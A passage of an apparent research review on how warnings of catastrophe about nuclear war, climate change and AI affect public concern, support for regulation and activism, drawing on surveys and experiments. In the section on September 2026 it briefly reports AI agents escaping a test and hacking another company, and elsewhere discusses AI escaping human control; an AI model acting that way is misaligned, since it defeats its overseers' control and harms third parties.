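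Steyaert (1985) had predicted that viewers would be less inclined to try to stop nuclear war, because the film would frighten them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. In Schofield and Pavelchak's survey, viewers did feel less able to help, but their intentions to act still rose. This doesn't fit well with the view that fear without a way out leads to despair. It could be consistent with Witte's model if most viewers had not yet reached the critical point, but the survey gives no way to check.

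Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, also looked at behaviour. They telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after, and examined how people had contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform opinions about weapons or nuclear war, or set off a new antinuclear crusade. The one surprise was that President Reagan gained support as people rallied round the government. ABC's interview with his secretary of state after the film may have helped.

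The controversy before the broadcast may explain why the two results differ. Journalists and campaigners had argued about the film for weeks before anyone saw it, and Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in people who never watched. If the controversy caused much of the change, then the people whom Crossen and colleagues telephoned just before the film had already changed, and a comparison within one evening would miss it. The other survey left a longer gap, so other news could also have affected its results. Three days after the broadcast, for example, Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in Geneva.

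The study that reported stronger intentions did not check whether people acted on them, and the study that looked for action found no surge. Some people probably never acted on their new intentions, as happened with the Dutch petition against cruise missiles. It would have been interesting to see how people responded to the same film in October 1982, a few weeks before a freeze question was on the ballot.

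### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate researchers have since run much larger experiments than anyone attempted in the 1980s. Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) ran a "megastudy", which tests many messages at once on the same outcomes so that researchers can compare them directly. They recruited 59,440 people in 63 countries and gave each person one of eleven messages or exercises, or a passage from a literary text for comparison. One of the eleven was a "doom and gloom" account of what climate change would do.

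Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate post on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task to have real trees planted. They searched pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and earned one tree for each page they completed, up to eight.

The gloomy text raised willingness to share by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other message, and raised it even among people who mostly did not believe in climate change. But its readers then completed fewer pages of numbers than the comparison group. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that readers may have concluded that planting a few trees was futile against such an enormous problem, and mention learned helplessness.

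Lack of time, rather than gloom, may explain why some messages reduced tree planting. None of the eleven messages increased it, and four reduced it. Those four included an appeal to work together and an exercise in which people wrote to a child about what they were doing for the climate, neither of which is especially gloomy. The four also took the longest to complete, so participants may have had less time left to search for numbers. Some of the negative effects persisted when the researchers adjusted for time, so time may not fully explain them. Even if gloom did reduce people's effort, searching for numbers is not a way to demand action from a government or company. The result does show that a message can succeed at prompting an easy action and fail at prompting a laborious one, which is a good reason to distrust shares and likes as a measure of a campaign.

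Spampatti and Doell (2025), in *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, studied the 5,167 people who had read the gloomy text. Reading it made them more angry, anxious, depressed, afraid and guilty. People who felt these emotions more strongly scored higher on every outcome, including tree planting. Those who scored lower tended to be indifferent, and helplessness mattered less than indifference. These results are compatible with the finding that the gloomy text reduced planting, because Spampatti and Doell compared its readers with one another. The readers it upset most may already have cared most about the climate.

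### From sharing a post to writing to Congress

In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) studied actions much closer to activation. They assigned 31,324 US residents to one of 17 messages or exercises, or to a group that got none, and measured three kinds of advocacy. Public advocacy included signing up for a climate group's newsletter, sharing a video and committing to attend a march. Political advocacy included signing a petition, writing to a representative and supporting climate-friendly politicians. Financial advocacy meant donating to environmental groups and committing to leave banks that fund fossil fuels.

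The intervention that worked most consistently described successful campaigns and told people that they would feel happier and more connected if they joined in. Its main example was the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists, which it credited with helping to advance climate policies through the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. It then asked people to write about their own experiences. The intervention raised public advocacy by 10 percentage points and political advocacy by 6. Follow-up analyses suggested that it worked mainly by strengthening people's belief that they could make a difference together, though the emotional benefits it described also mattered. These results are some of the best evidence that this belief makes people more likely to act.

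A message that asked people to protect America's "pure" and "sacred" nature did about as well, and it had the largest effect on financial advocacy (6 points). It was also one of the few that moved Republicans. Another message followed Witte's theory by pairing frightening consequences with solutions, and added that the poor would suffer most. It did not rank first or second on any of the three kinds of advocacy.

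The 10 points are a shift in an average score across four actions, some of which were only commitments, so they do not mean that 10 more people in every hundred became activists. The researchers did measure one action that takes real effort, writing a letter that they then delivered to the person's representative. In the group that saw no message, 41% wrote one, a remarkably high figure that probably reflects how the survey put the letter directly in front of people. A different message, which presented protecting the environment as patriotic, increased letter writing the most. It raised the odds of writing by 27%, which would take the figure from 41% to about 47%. Nobody knows how long any of these effects lasted, because only a quarter of participants answered a second survey two weeks later.

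In a field trial, *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) found that Facebook advertisements telling people not to stand by idly drew more clicks than advertisements with a polite request. They worked with the protest movement Extinction Rebellion on the advertisements, which invited people to a local talk and reached more than 350,000 users in and around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. Each advertisement had a picture of flooding, a protest or a diverse group of people, and the urgent instruction did best with the picture of a flood.

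Focus group participants had told the researchers the opposite, that they preferred polite requests, according to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026). Asking people which message would move them could therefore mislead anyone planning an AI campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking of AI messages also rests on what people said.

The trial is good evidence about wording and pictures, but it did not test alarm against efficacy, because every advertisement, frightening or not, offered the same nearby thing to do. Its results therefore fit the idea that an alarming picture helps when an action comes with it. Glessmer (2026) points out in *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026) on “Tell don’t ask”* that even the best combination got clicks from only about 2% of people in the most responsive city and 1.5% in the other two. Shreedhar said in the interview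 *Tell, don’t ask* (2026) that the team could not measure attendance at the talks. Cardiff responded least although it faces a higher risk of flooding, perhaps because people there did not know about the risk or did not connect it with climate change.

### Does climate distress lead to activism?

Surveys are the main source of evidence about how people act when they worry about the climate for years, and they show that more anxious people do more on average. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) combined 20 studies of 34,206 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between anxiety about the environment and action to protect it. The correlation was stronger for collective action such as activism (0.36) than for private habits (0.22). Even the stronger correlation means that differences in anxiety account for only about 13% of the differences in collective action.

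The studies varied widely, though. The researchers estimated that a new study could plausibly find anything from −0.22, with anxious people doing less, to 0.61. Stanley, Hogg and colleagues (2021), in *From anger to action*, found one of the negative results in a national survey of Australians. People who were more anxious about climate change took less collective action, while those who were angrier took more. People who felt more depressed about it also took more, the opposite of what we would expect if despair made them give up.

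Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as anxiety. The Australian survey asked how anxious or afraid climate change made people feel. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* (Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 2,087 people in the UK whether climate change stopped them from sleeping, concentrating or having fun with friends. More anxious people were more likely to say they would take up activism in the next year, but the study's definition of activism included persuading relatives to cut their emissions. Wolstenholme and colleagues also cite a survey of 32 countries that found climate anxiety was linked to activism in only 12 of them.

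Resignation is closer to hopelessness than to anxiety. *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness* (Saalwirth, 2026) found that, in two German samples of just over 300 people each, people who worried more about the environment did more to protect it. Hopeless people were less satisfied with their lives, but did as much for the environment as others. They had not obviously stopped acting, although people can easily keep up a habit such as recycling after they stop believing it helps.

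Surveys taken at a single point in time cannot show whether distress causes action or action causes distress. Two studies followed people over time, and neither supports the simple idea that fear builds up until people act. McLean (2024), in *Do Climate Anxiety and Pro-Environmental Behaviour Affect One Another?*, surveyed 700 Australians and New Zealanders every month for five months. When people were more anxious than usual, they did neither more nor less than usual for the environment the following month. However, few of them were very anxious, so the study provides little evidence about severe distress.

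*A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026) compared young British activists and environmental volunteers with other young people over a year. After six months, the activists and volunteers had become more distressed about the climate than the comparison group, even allowing for where they had started, but they were also more hopeful and felt more connected to other people. By twelve months, their distress had fallen below its original level. The 241 people who began the study had chosen their own groups, so other differences between them may explain some of these results. Still, the results suggest that activism may cause part of the anxiety that surveys find in activists, because joining a movement means spending a lot of time with bad news.

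### How far do these cases apply to AI?

Campaigners against nuclear weapons could point to two destroyed cities, and climate campaigners can point to floods and heatwaves, but there has been no machine takeover for AI campaigners to point to. Trippenbach and colleagues use this difference to explain why *The Day After* moved people, and they add that every schoolchild sees pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

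The argument is plausible, but *The Day After* is poor support for it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Schofield and Pavelchak's survey as evidence that the film mobilised the public, although the survey recorded only intentions, along with a loss of faith in political action. Hiroshima may have made nuclear war easy to imagine, but viewers could not learn from it how to prevent one. An equally vivid film about AI might have the same mixed effect.

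Climate change and AI also differ in how strongly people believe in the danger. Participants in the 63-country megastudy rated their belief in climate change at about 86 out of 100 on average. Among those at 65 or below, the gloomy text appeared to reduce support for climate policy. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which both experts and the public consider catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. If people respond to gloomy messages about AI as they did to those about climate, a message about AI catastrophe could reduce support among a much larger share of its audience than a climate message does.

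The demand was also simpler in the nuclear case. Two governments owned nearly all the warheads, and satellites could photograph many of the missile silos. Several companies in more than one country develop the most capable AI models, and satellite photos of a data centre don't show what is running inside it. AI campaigners can copy the freeze campaign's one-sentence demand, but they will find it harder to explain how anyone would check that all sides were complying.

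AI is more comparable to climate change than to nuclear war in that many people use the technology they would be asking to restrict. Most people use fossil fuels every day, and many now use AI at work or at home, so they risk losing something they value if they demand restrictions on either one. Few voters had any personal use for nuclear missiles, although many in the American South worked for the armed forces or their contractors, and Roach and Tullos describe how hard that made it to campaign there.

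The message with the most consistent effects in Goldwert and colleagues' megastudy described a movement and a law that it had helped to pass. Apart from some local campaigns against data centres, people who want to slow AI down have few victories of that kind, and they would need some before they could honestly use the same message.

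## Does the public's fear of AI come with a demand for action?

In 2026 polls, most people who worried about AI also wanted their government to restrain it, but many of them doubted that the government would.

### What people told pollsters

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

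In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. When made to choose, 73% said it mattered more to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it mattered more to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

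Two other September polls produced more alarming headlines. *Are You Worried Too?* (Song, 2026) describes a CNN poll of 1,206 adults in which 88% were fearful about AI surpassing human intelligence and 12% were optimistic. Those figures add up to 100%, so the poll seems to have offered no neutral answer, and some of the 88% may have been only slightly uneasy. In the same poll, 71% said the federal government was doing too little to oversee AI, including 85% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans.

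Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports on a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain that it could. Despite the headline, people can believe this without being terrified. Only 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing its development. Even if everyone who wanted a pause also saw that danger, nearly one adult in five saw it without wanting a pause. Some of those people may be resigned, but others may prefer a milder remedy or expect China to keep developing AI regardless.

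British surveys show a similar mixture. Researchers at King's College London surveyed more than 4,500 students, young adults, employers and members of the public. Desmarais reports in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* that seven in ten worried about the economic effects of job losses caused by AI. Among the general public, 66% wanted tighter regulation of AI companies, and 53% wanted a tax on companies that replace workers with AI.

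People's support for regulation depends on what they think they would lose by it. Social Europe (2026) presents a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, conducted in 2024 and 2025. Majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. But fewer people wanted strict rules on AI that replaces workers if new jobs came along with the losses. A poll that mentions only the dangers of AI will therefore show more support for regulation than a legislator would find when debating a real bill.

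### What changed after the warnings of September 2026?

The September polls took place during or soon after a series of warnings from inside the AI industry. OpenAI had disclosed over the summer that its agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that future systems could escape meaningful human control. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

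Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for AI companies to jointly slow development of the most powerful systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for stronger safeguards. President Trump rejected new restrictions, arguing that they would help China.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. The poll also provides the best comparison of opinion before and after those calls. In August, 36% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, and in September 39% did, the highest share since the question was first asked in March. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the rise could easily be chance. The poll could have missed a small change in opinion, but it would probably have detected a ten-point rise.

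Demand for regulation also seems to have changed little. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 68% of Americans in June and July said the government had done too little to regulate AI. CNN's 71% in September is close, although the two polls worded the question differently. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a clearer rise, from 60% wanting more regulation in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. That period includes the warnings but also nine months of other news.

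Worry had been growing well before September. The share of American voters concerned about AI rose from 56% in 2023 to 66% in a later Fox News poll. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. But Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing worry in the UK in the week of the warnings, though some of that growth may have begun earlier.

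One account of the longer trend contradicts these polls. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* claims that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and credits the figures to the Seismic Foundation's survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom were Seismic staff, wrote in November 2025 that this concern was "holding steady" at around 60%, and cited Seismic's survey as one of their sources.

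Seismic carried out that survey once, in June 2025, so the survey alone could not have measured a two-year fall. The 67% would have to come from an earlier survey, which may have used a different question or covered different countries. The 36% might also count only people who chose a stronger answer than "concerned", though that is a guess. The staff's version is more credible because they know the survey and their version fits better with the later polls. It is still a loose comparison, since "around 60%" combines separate polls, including a British government survey from 2023. The supposed collapse is not good evidence that warnings about extinction have made people stop caring.

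### Do the most worried people want the most regulation?

In Annenberg's earlier survey of 1,330 Americans, from February and March 2026, people who were more pessimistic about AI were more likely to say the government had done too little to regulate it, rather than too much or about the right amount. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the United States over the next ten years said the government had done too little. So did 79% of those who expected a somewhat negative impact and 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and harm. Among those who expected a very positive impact, the figure was 43%, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*.

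That last group had only about 90 people, so the 43% could be off by ten points or more. The 40-point gap between the most pessimistic and the most optimistic is still far too large to be chance. But 12% of the most pessimistic said the government had already done too much to regulate AI, about twice the share among those with milder or mixed expectations. This minority may distrust the government as much as the technology.

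The gap doesn't prove that fear makes people want regulation, because the influence could run the other way. Somebody who thinks the government is neglecting AI has good reason to expect AI to turn out badly. If Congress passed a strict law, she might become more optimistic about AI because her demand had been met.

Something else could also cause both attitudes. Party loyalty can't explain much of the gap, because Democrats were only 7 points more likely than Republicans to expect a negative impact (45% against 38%), although they were 24 points more likely to say the government had done too little. An older distrust of technology companies is a more plausible cause.

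Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, studied how such beliefs fit together, using a German survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned AI rules were adequate, and on their political orientation. The arrows between beliefs in their statistical model can't simply be read as causes, because the results partly reflect the researchers' assumptions. For example, they allowed political orientation to influence views about AI but ruled out the reverse in advance.

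People can also want regulation without being especially afraid. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that respondents supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government testing of AI systems for risks, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" that would let companies turn off AI in a crisis.

Annenberg's two surveys provide a stronger test, because 1,241 people answered both. Between the spring and the summer, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be chance, so growing pessimism about AI in general does not explain the increased opposition. Fear may still make people more willing to act on their opinions, but a poll about opinions can't show whether it does.

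### Do people expect anyone to act?

Most Americans who want AI regulated doubt the government that would have to do it. CBS News (2026) reported in May that two-thirds of Americans did not think government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately, and 20% thought it "certainly" would not. An earlier Fox News poll found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had hardly changed since 2023.

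Americans also don't think a change of party would help much. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job.

Neither question measured whether people had given up, though the answers look like resignation. The CBS question was about what the government *will* do, and the Fox question was about what it *can* do. Those two beliefs should affect people differently. A voter who thinks the government could control AI but won't has much more reason to put pressure on it than one who thinks it couldn't control AI even if it tried.

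Two participants in the AP-NORC poll, both quoted by Fortune, illustrate the difference. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, wanted AI regulated and was frustrated that President Trump opposed regulation and was letting companies "do whatever they want". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, expected self-driving trucks to take his job and also thought of the film *Terminator*. He said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Theusch sounds closer to resignation, though he didn't say whether the government could control AI.

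People also distrust some potential regulators more than others. Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted experts from outside both the government and the AI industry to regulate AI. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, which MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported in October, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to do it. Many people who have lost faith in politicians therefore still think somebody could regulate AI, which is evidence against widespread resignation.

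### Six groups of British voters

The most detailed study of how fear, trust and political activity are related comes from the UK. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) used a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults from December 2025 and five focus groups. Stone sorted people into six "mindsets" according to how they felt about AI. The table lists them from least to most concerned.

| Mindset | Share of adults | More concerned than excited about AI | Trust the government to control AI | Want strong AI laws |
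|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16% | 27% | 41% | 69% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 62% | 17% | 73% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 81% | 10% | 94% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 83% | 10% | 90% |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 97% | 3% | 96% |

The people most concerned about AI want laws the most and trust the government the least. Stone used both concern and distrust to define the groups, which partly explains the link between them. Support for laws was not among the criteria Stone lists, so its link with concern is more informative. But more than two-thirds of the Market Optimists also want strong laws, which is more evidence that people can want AI regulated without being afraid of it.

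The 85% support for strong laws may partly reflect the question's wording, since the only alternative was to trust companies to innovate responsibly, which just 10% chose. But on most questions people still chose protection when Stone attached a benefit to the other option. For example, 70% wanted to restrict training AI on creators' work without permission and payment, although Stone presented the alternative as necessary to keep the UK competitive. They were closely divided only on whether the National Health Service should share anonymised patient data with researchers and companies to develop new treatments, which 48% opposed and 41% favoured.

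Stone claims that people who want stronger regulation are more politically active and more likely to vote than those who don't. If so, ignoring them would be riskier for politicians. But Stone's activity figures compare mindsets rather than supporters and opponents of regulation. In the previous year, 57% of Alarmed Populists and 53% of Pragmatic Sceptics had signed a petition, and about a quarter had contacted their member of parliament. Among Market Optimists, 45% had done nothing political.

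This difference is smaller than it appears. If 45% of Market Optimists did nothing, then 55% did something, and the share among Pragmatic Sceptics could be the same. Market Optimists are also a poor substitute for opponents of regulation, since most of them support it. The least active group Stone mentions is the Uncertain Middle, where 53% did nothing although 73% want strong laws. Supporters of regulation may well be more active, but showing this would take a direct comparison, and even that would not show that they are active about AI, since the petitions could have been about anything.

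Stone also claims that trust determines where worried voters go when they leave the governing Labour Party. In Stone's account, those who think the system can still be repaired move to the Green Party and demand tougher rules, while those who have given up on it move to Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Stone's clearest examples are the Pragmatic Sceptics, 40% of whom intend to vote Green, and the Disengaged Traditionalists, 40% of whom intend to vote Reform.

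However, trust in the government is equally low in both groups, at 10%. The Traditionalists are somewhat more likely to say they do not trust it at all (54% against 46%), but they are also older and less likely to have professional jobs, and far fewer of them have used AI. Any of these differences might explain their votes. The Alarmed Populists fit the theory worse. They trust the government least, so they should favour Reform most strongly, but 28% intend to vote Green and 25% Reform. Stone also found that Reform had gained more support in regions where more people distrusted the government, which fits the theory. But there are only about a dozen regions, and many other differences between them could produce the same pattern.

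Stone denies that demanding action while distrusting the government amounts to despair. Stone thinks people believe the government could control AI but is too close to the industry to do it. A policy researcher in one focus group said that giving up on rules because the government had failed "would be surrender". But the survey asked people whether they trusted the government "to be able to control AI", and 80% did not. Several of the people Stone quotes on this point work in or near government, so they may have more faith in what it could do than most voters. The survey supports a more pessimistic view than the focus groups, but it doesn't show how many of the people who want strong laws think those laws would work.

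### How much does AI matter to voters?

People can want regulation and still vote on other issues. When the UK AI Compass asked what issues mattered most, 29% chose the cost of living, 23% immigration, 17% the NHS and 11% jobs. AI was in the low single digits. So probably few people left Labour because of AI, even though those who left were more worried about it (74% of those who went to Reform and 79% of those who went to the Greens, against 58% of those who stayed).

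Stone argues that this ranking understates the importance of AI because people encounter it through other problems, such as software that rejects their job applications or raises their insurance premiums. That is plausible, and these problems give campaigners a way to raise the subject. But an applicant angry at being rejected may blame the employer or immigration, and never ask for a rule about AI.

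In the United States, AI seems to have risen further up the public's list of priorities. Navigator Research found in October that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, although inflation and the economy still came first. Exit polls from the November midterm elections found that AI and data centres were a decisive or major factor for 56% of voters, according to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli news report.

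The 56% and the British single digits come from very different questions. A voter can call several issues major factors in her decision, but she can name only one or two as the most important. The exit polls also combined AI with data centres, so a voter who wanted to stop a noisy data centre near her house counts the same as one who feared human extinction.

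## What do warnings of catastrophe do to the people who read them?

Since 2023, researchers have shown people articles, headlines, videos and short stories about AI catastrophe and then asked them about the danger. The warnings usually made people think the risk was greater, and some made them more supportive of regulation. Very few researchers checked whether people then acted or gave up.

### How far do people's estimates move?

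The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public aware of threats to human survival, ran one of the first studies of such warnings. Its *Paper Summary* (2023) reports that 500 Americans and Dutch people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles.

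The study had no comparison group that watched something unrelated, so some of the rise may have come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. That answer would not have been hard to guess, since one of the videos was called "Elon Musk LAST WARNING". The researchers also asked people to rank possible causes of extinction, and on average 40% ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. Anyone who ranked AI lower was counted as "no effect", so the figure leaves out any shift in the opposite direction.

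*AI x-risk in the news*, the group's follow-up the same year, measured concern on a scale from 0 to 10. Concern rose by an average of 1.3 points after items from CNBC and Time, but by less than a point after items from Fox News. The researchers suggested that reputable outlets might be more persuasive. But the outlets had published different stories, so the content could equally explain the difference.

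A less rigorous poll suggests that much of this movement may be noise. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. They estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or leave it largely powerless, read one short argument, and estimated again. The real arguments raised estimates by an average of about 1.3 percentage points. 65% of people kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it.

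The pollsters included one dummy among the eleven arguments. They introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People found it more compelling than eight of the ten real arguments, although it was among the three that did least to raise their estimates. Presumably, some people were not reading closely, or were rating how sensible the argument sounded rather than whether it was a reason to worry.

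In an earlier round, the pollsters had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. The sample is very small, but the result is a reason to be cautious about all of these studies, because people outside an experiment usually hear the other side as well.

The least persuasive argument was that experts think there is a substantial chance of extinction, such as 5%. Participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so the experts' number may have reassured many of them.

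### An evening at Harvard

The most recent before-and-after study took place at a public lecture. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience also asked questions.

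In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50% to 70%.

The change was smaller than the rise in the median from 50% to 70% suggests. People chose from seven ranges, and those figures are the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% ranges, so someone who went from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Still, 29 people chose a higher range the second time and only 6 chose a lower one, which is very unlikely to be chance.

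The study had no control group, but the two surveys were only about an hour apart, so something about the evening, rather than outside news, probably changed people's minds. The arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have felt social pressure, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who thinks AI will probably kill everyone. Forty people also answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early or ignored the second because they were unimpressed.

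The audience had chosen to come, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the general public would react. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates about 40% did.

People who were new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who said they had previously heard "a little" about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. However, people reported their prior knowledge only after the event, and those who had just changed their minds might have been more inclined to say they had known little.

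If warnings do affect people new to the subject most, another warning today may have less effect than those in the 2023 and 2024 studies. Most Americans say they followed the AI companies' September 2026 calls for a slowdown, which means far fewer people would be hearing about the danger for the first time.

### A frightening article, a hopeful one and a mixture

Raising people's estimates of the risk does little for a campaigner unless those people also want something done. A master's student at the University of Oxford tested this in 2023, in an experiment that also compared different tones. The student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into three groups that each read an article and a fourth that was the control.

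All three articles said that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because somebody misused them or because they escaped human control. The rest of the fear article dealt only with the risks. The hope article went on to describe promising work to reduce them, while the mixed article began with fear and moved on to hope. Afterwards, participants reported how they had felt while reading and gave their views on the danger and what to do about it.

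The fear article raised readers' sense of the risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high"), 9% of those who read the fear article gave the risk a 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave it a 1 was a third of the control group's. The fear that readers reported accounted for most of the effect. But readers also found the fear article less credible, which reduced its effect. A campaigner who makes a message more frightening could therefore lose readers because they stop believing it, even if none of them despair.

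The student then asked two questions about policy, and the answers to them differed in an interesting way.

The first was whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three groups of readers supported this more than the control group did. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. The hope article's result is surprising because people who felt more afraid were more supportive, and this article frightened people less. This seems to be because its readers were more likely to think regulation would work, a belief the health research calls response efficacy, and also found the article more credible.

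The fear article had the strongest effect on the second question, which was about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support for a pause was higher among people who felt afraid and lower among people who felt hopeful.

So the hope article seems to have raised support for a regulator and lowered support for a six-month pause. This makes sense, because someone who learns that researchers are making progress on safety has more reason to believe that a regulator could insist on it, and less reason to think that everybody must stop work for six months. A message about solutions can make people more willing to support a particular law while making the situation seem less urgent, so whether it helps a campaigner depends on what they are asking for.

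The experiment fits neither of the main views about fear very well. If fear led to despair, an article about catastrophe that offered no way out should have made people less interested in remedies, but it made them more interested. Yet Republicans in the study thought the risk was higher than others did and were less supportive of regulating AI, so a lack of alarm doesn't explain their lower support. Witte's model seems to predict that the mixed article, which combined a threat with reasons to think people could deal with it, would work best. That article didn't clearly do better than the other two on any measure, but this is only a weak test of the model, because none of the articles tried to persuade readers that nothing would work.

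The student listed some of the reasons to be careful with these results. Each tone had only one article, and the student wrote all three. The hope article may have done well because it had a better example or a clearer explanation, in which case another hopeful article might fail. The student asked about emotions partly to deal with this problem, but that doesn't solve it, because only the articles were assigned at random. Someone who already disliked AI might have been both more frightened by the article and more in favour of a pause.

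The student also admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses and to having trouble choosing a statistical analysis. With roughly 300 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two articles. The three articles may therefore differ in how well they win support for regulation, in ways the experiment was too small to detect.

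### Do catastrophe headlines distract from present harms?

Some critics of extinction warnings worry more that the warnings distract people than that they cause despair. In a 2023 editorial, for example, *Nature* asked people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. If the critics are right, a campaign about catastrophe could weaken demands for action on biased software or job losses.

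Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Except for a control group, which saw no headlines, each participant saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to make them sound alike.

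The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently make people take the immediate risks less seriously. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms (by 0.18 points), perhaps because any alarming news about AI makes the whole technology look worse.

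One result supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who had seen the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of significance. In the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance. Together, these results are good evidence against the distraction effect among Americans, but the evidence is weaker for Britain because the third experiment had no British participants.

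Warnings of catastrophe may still distract people who have to choose between problems. People in a survey can give a high rating to every problem on the list, but a legislator has to choose which bill to spend the year on, and an editor has only one front page. The critics were worried about that kind of attention too. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

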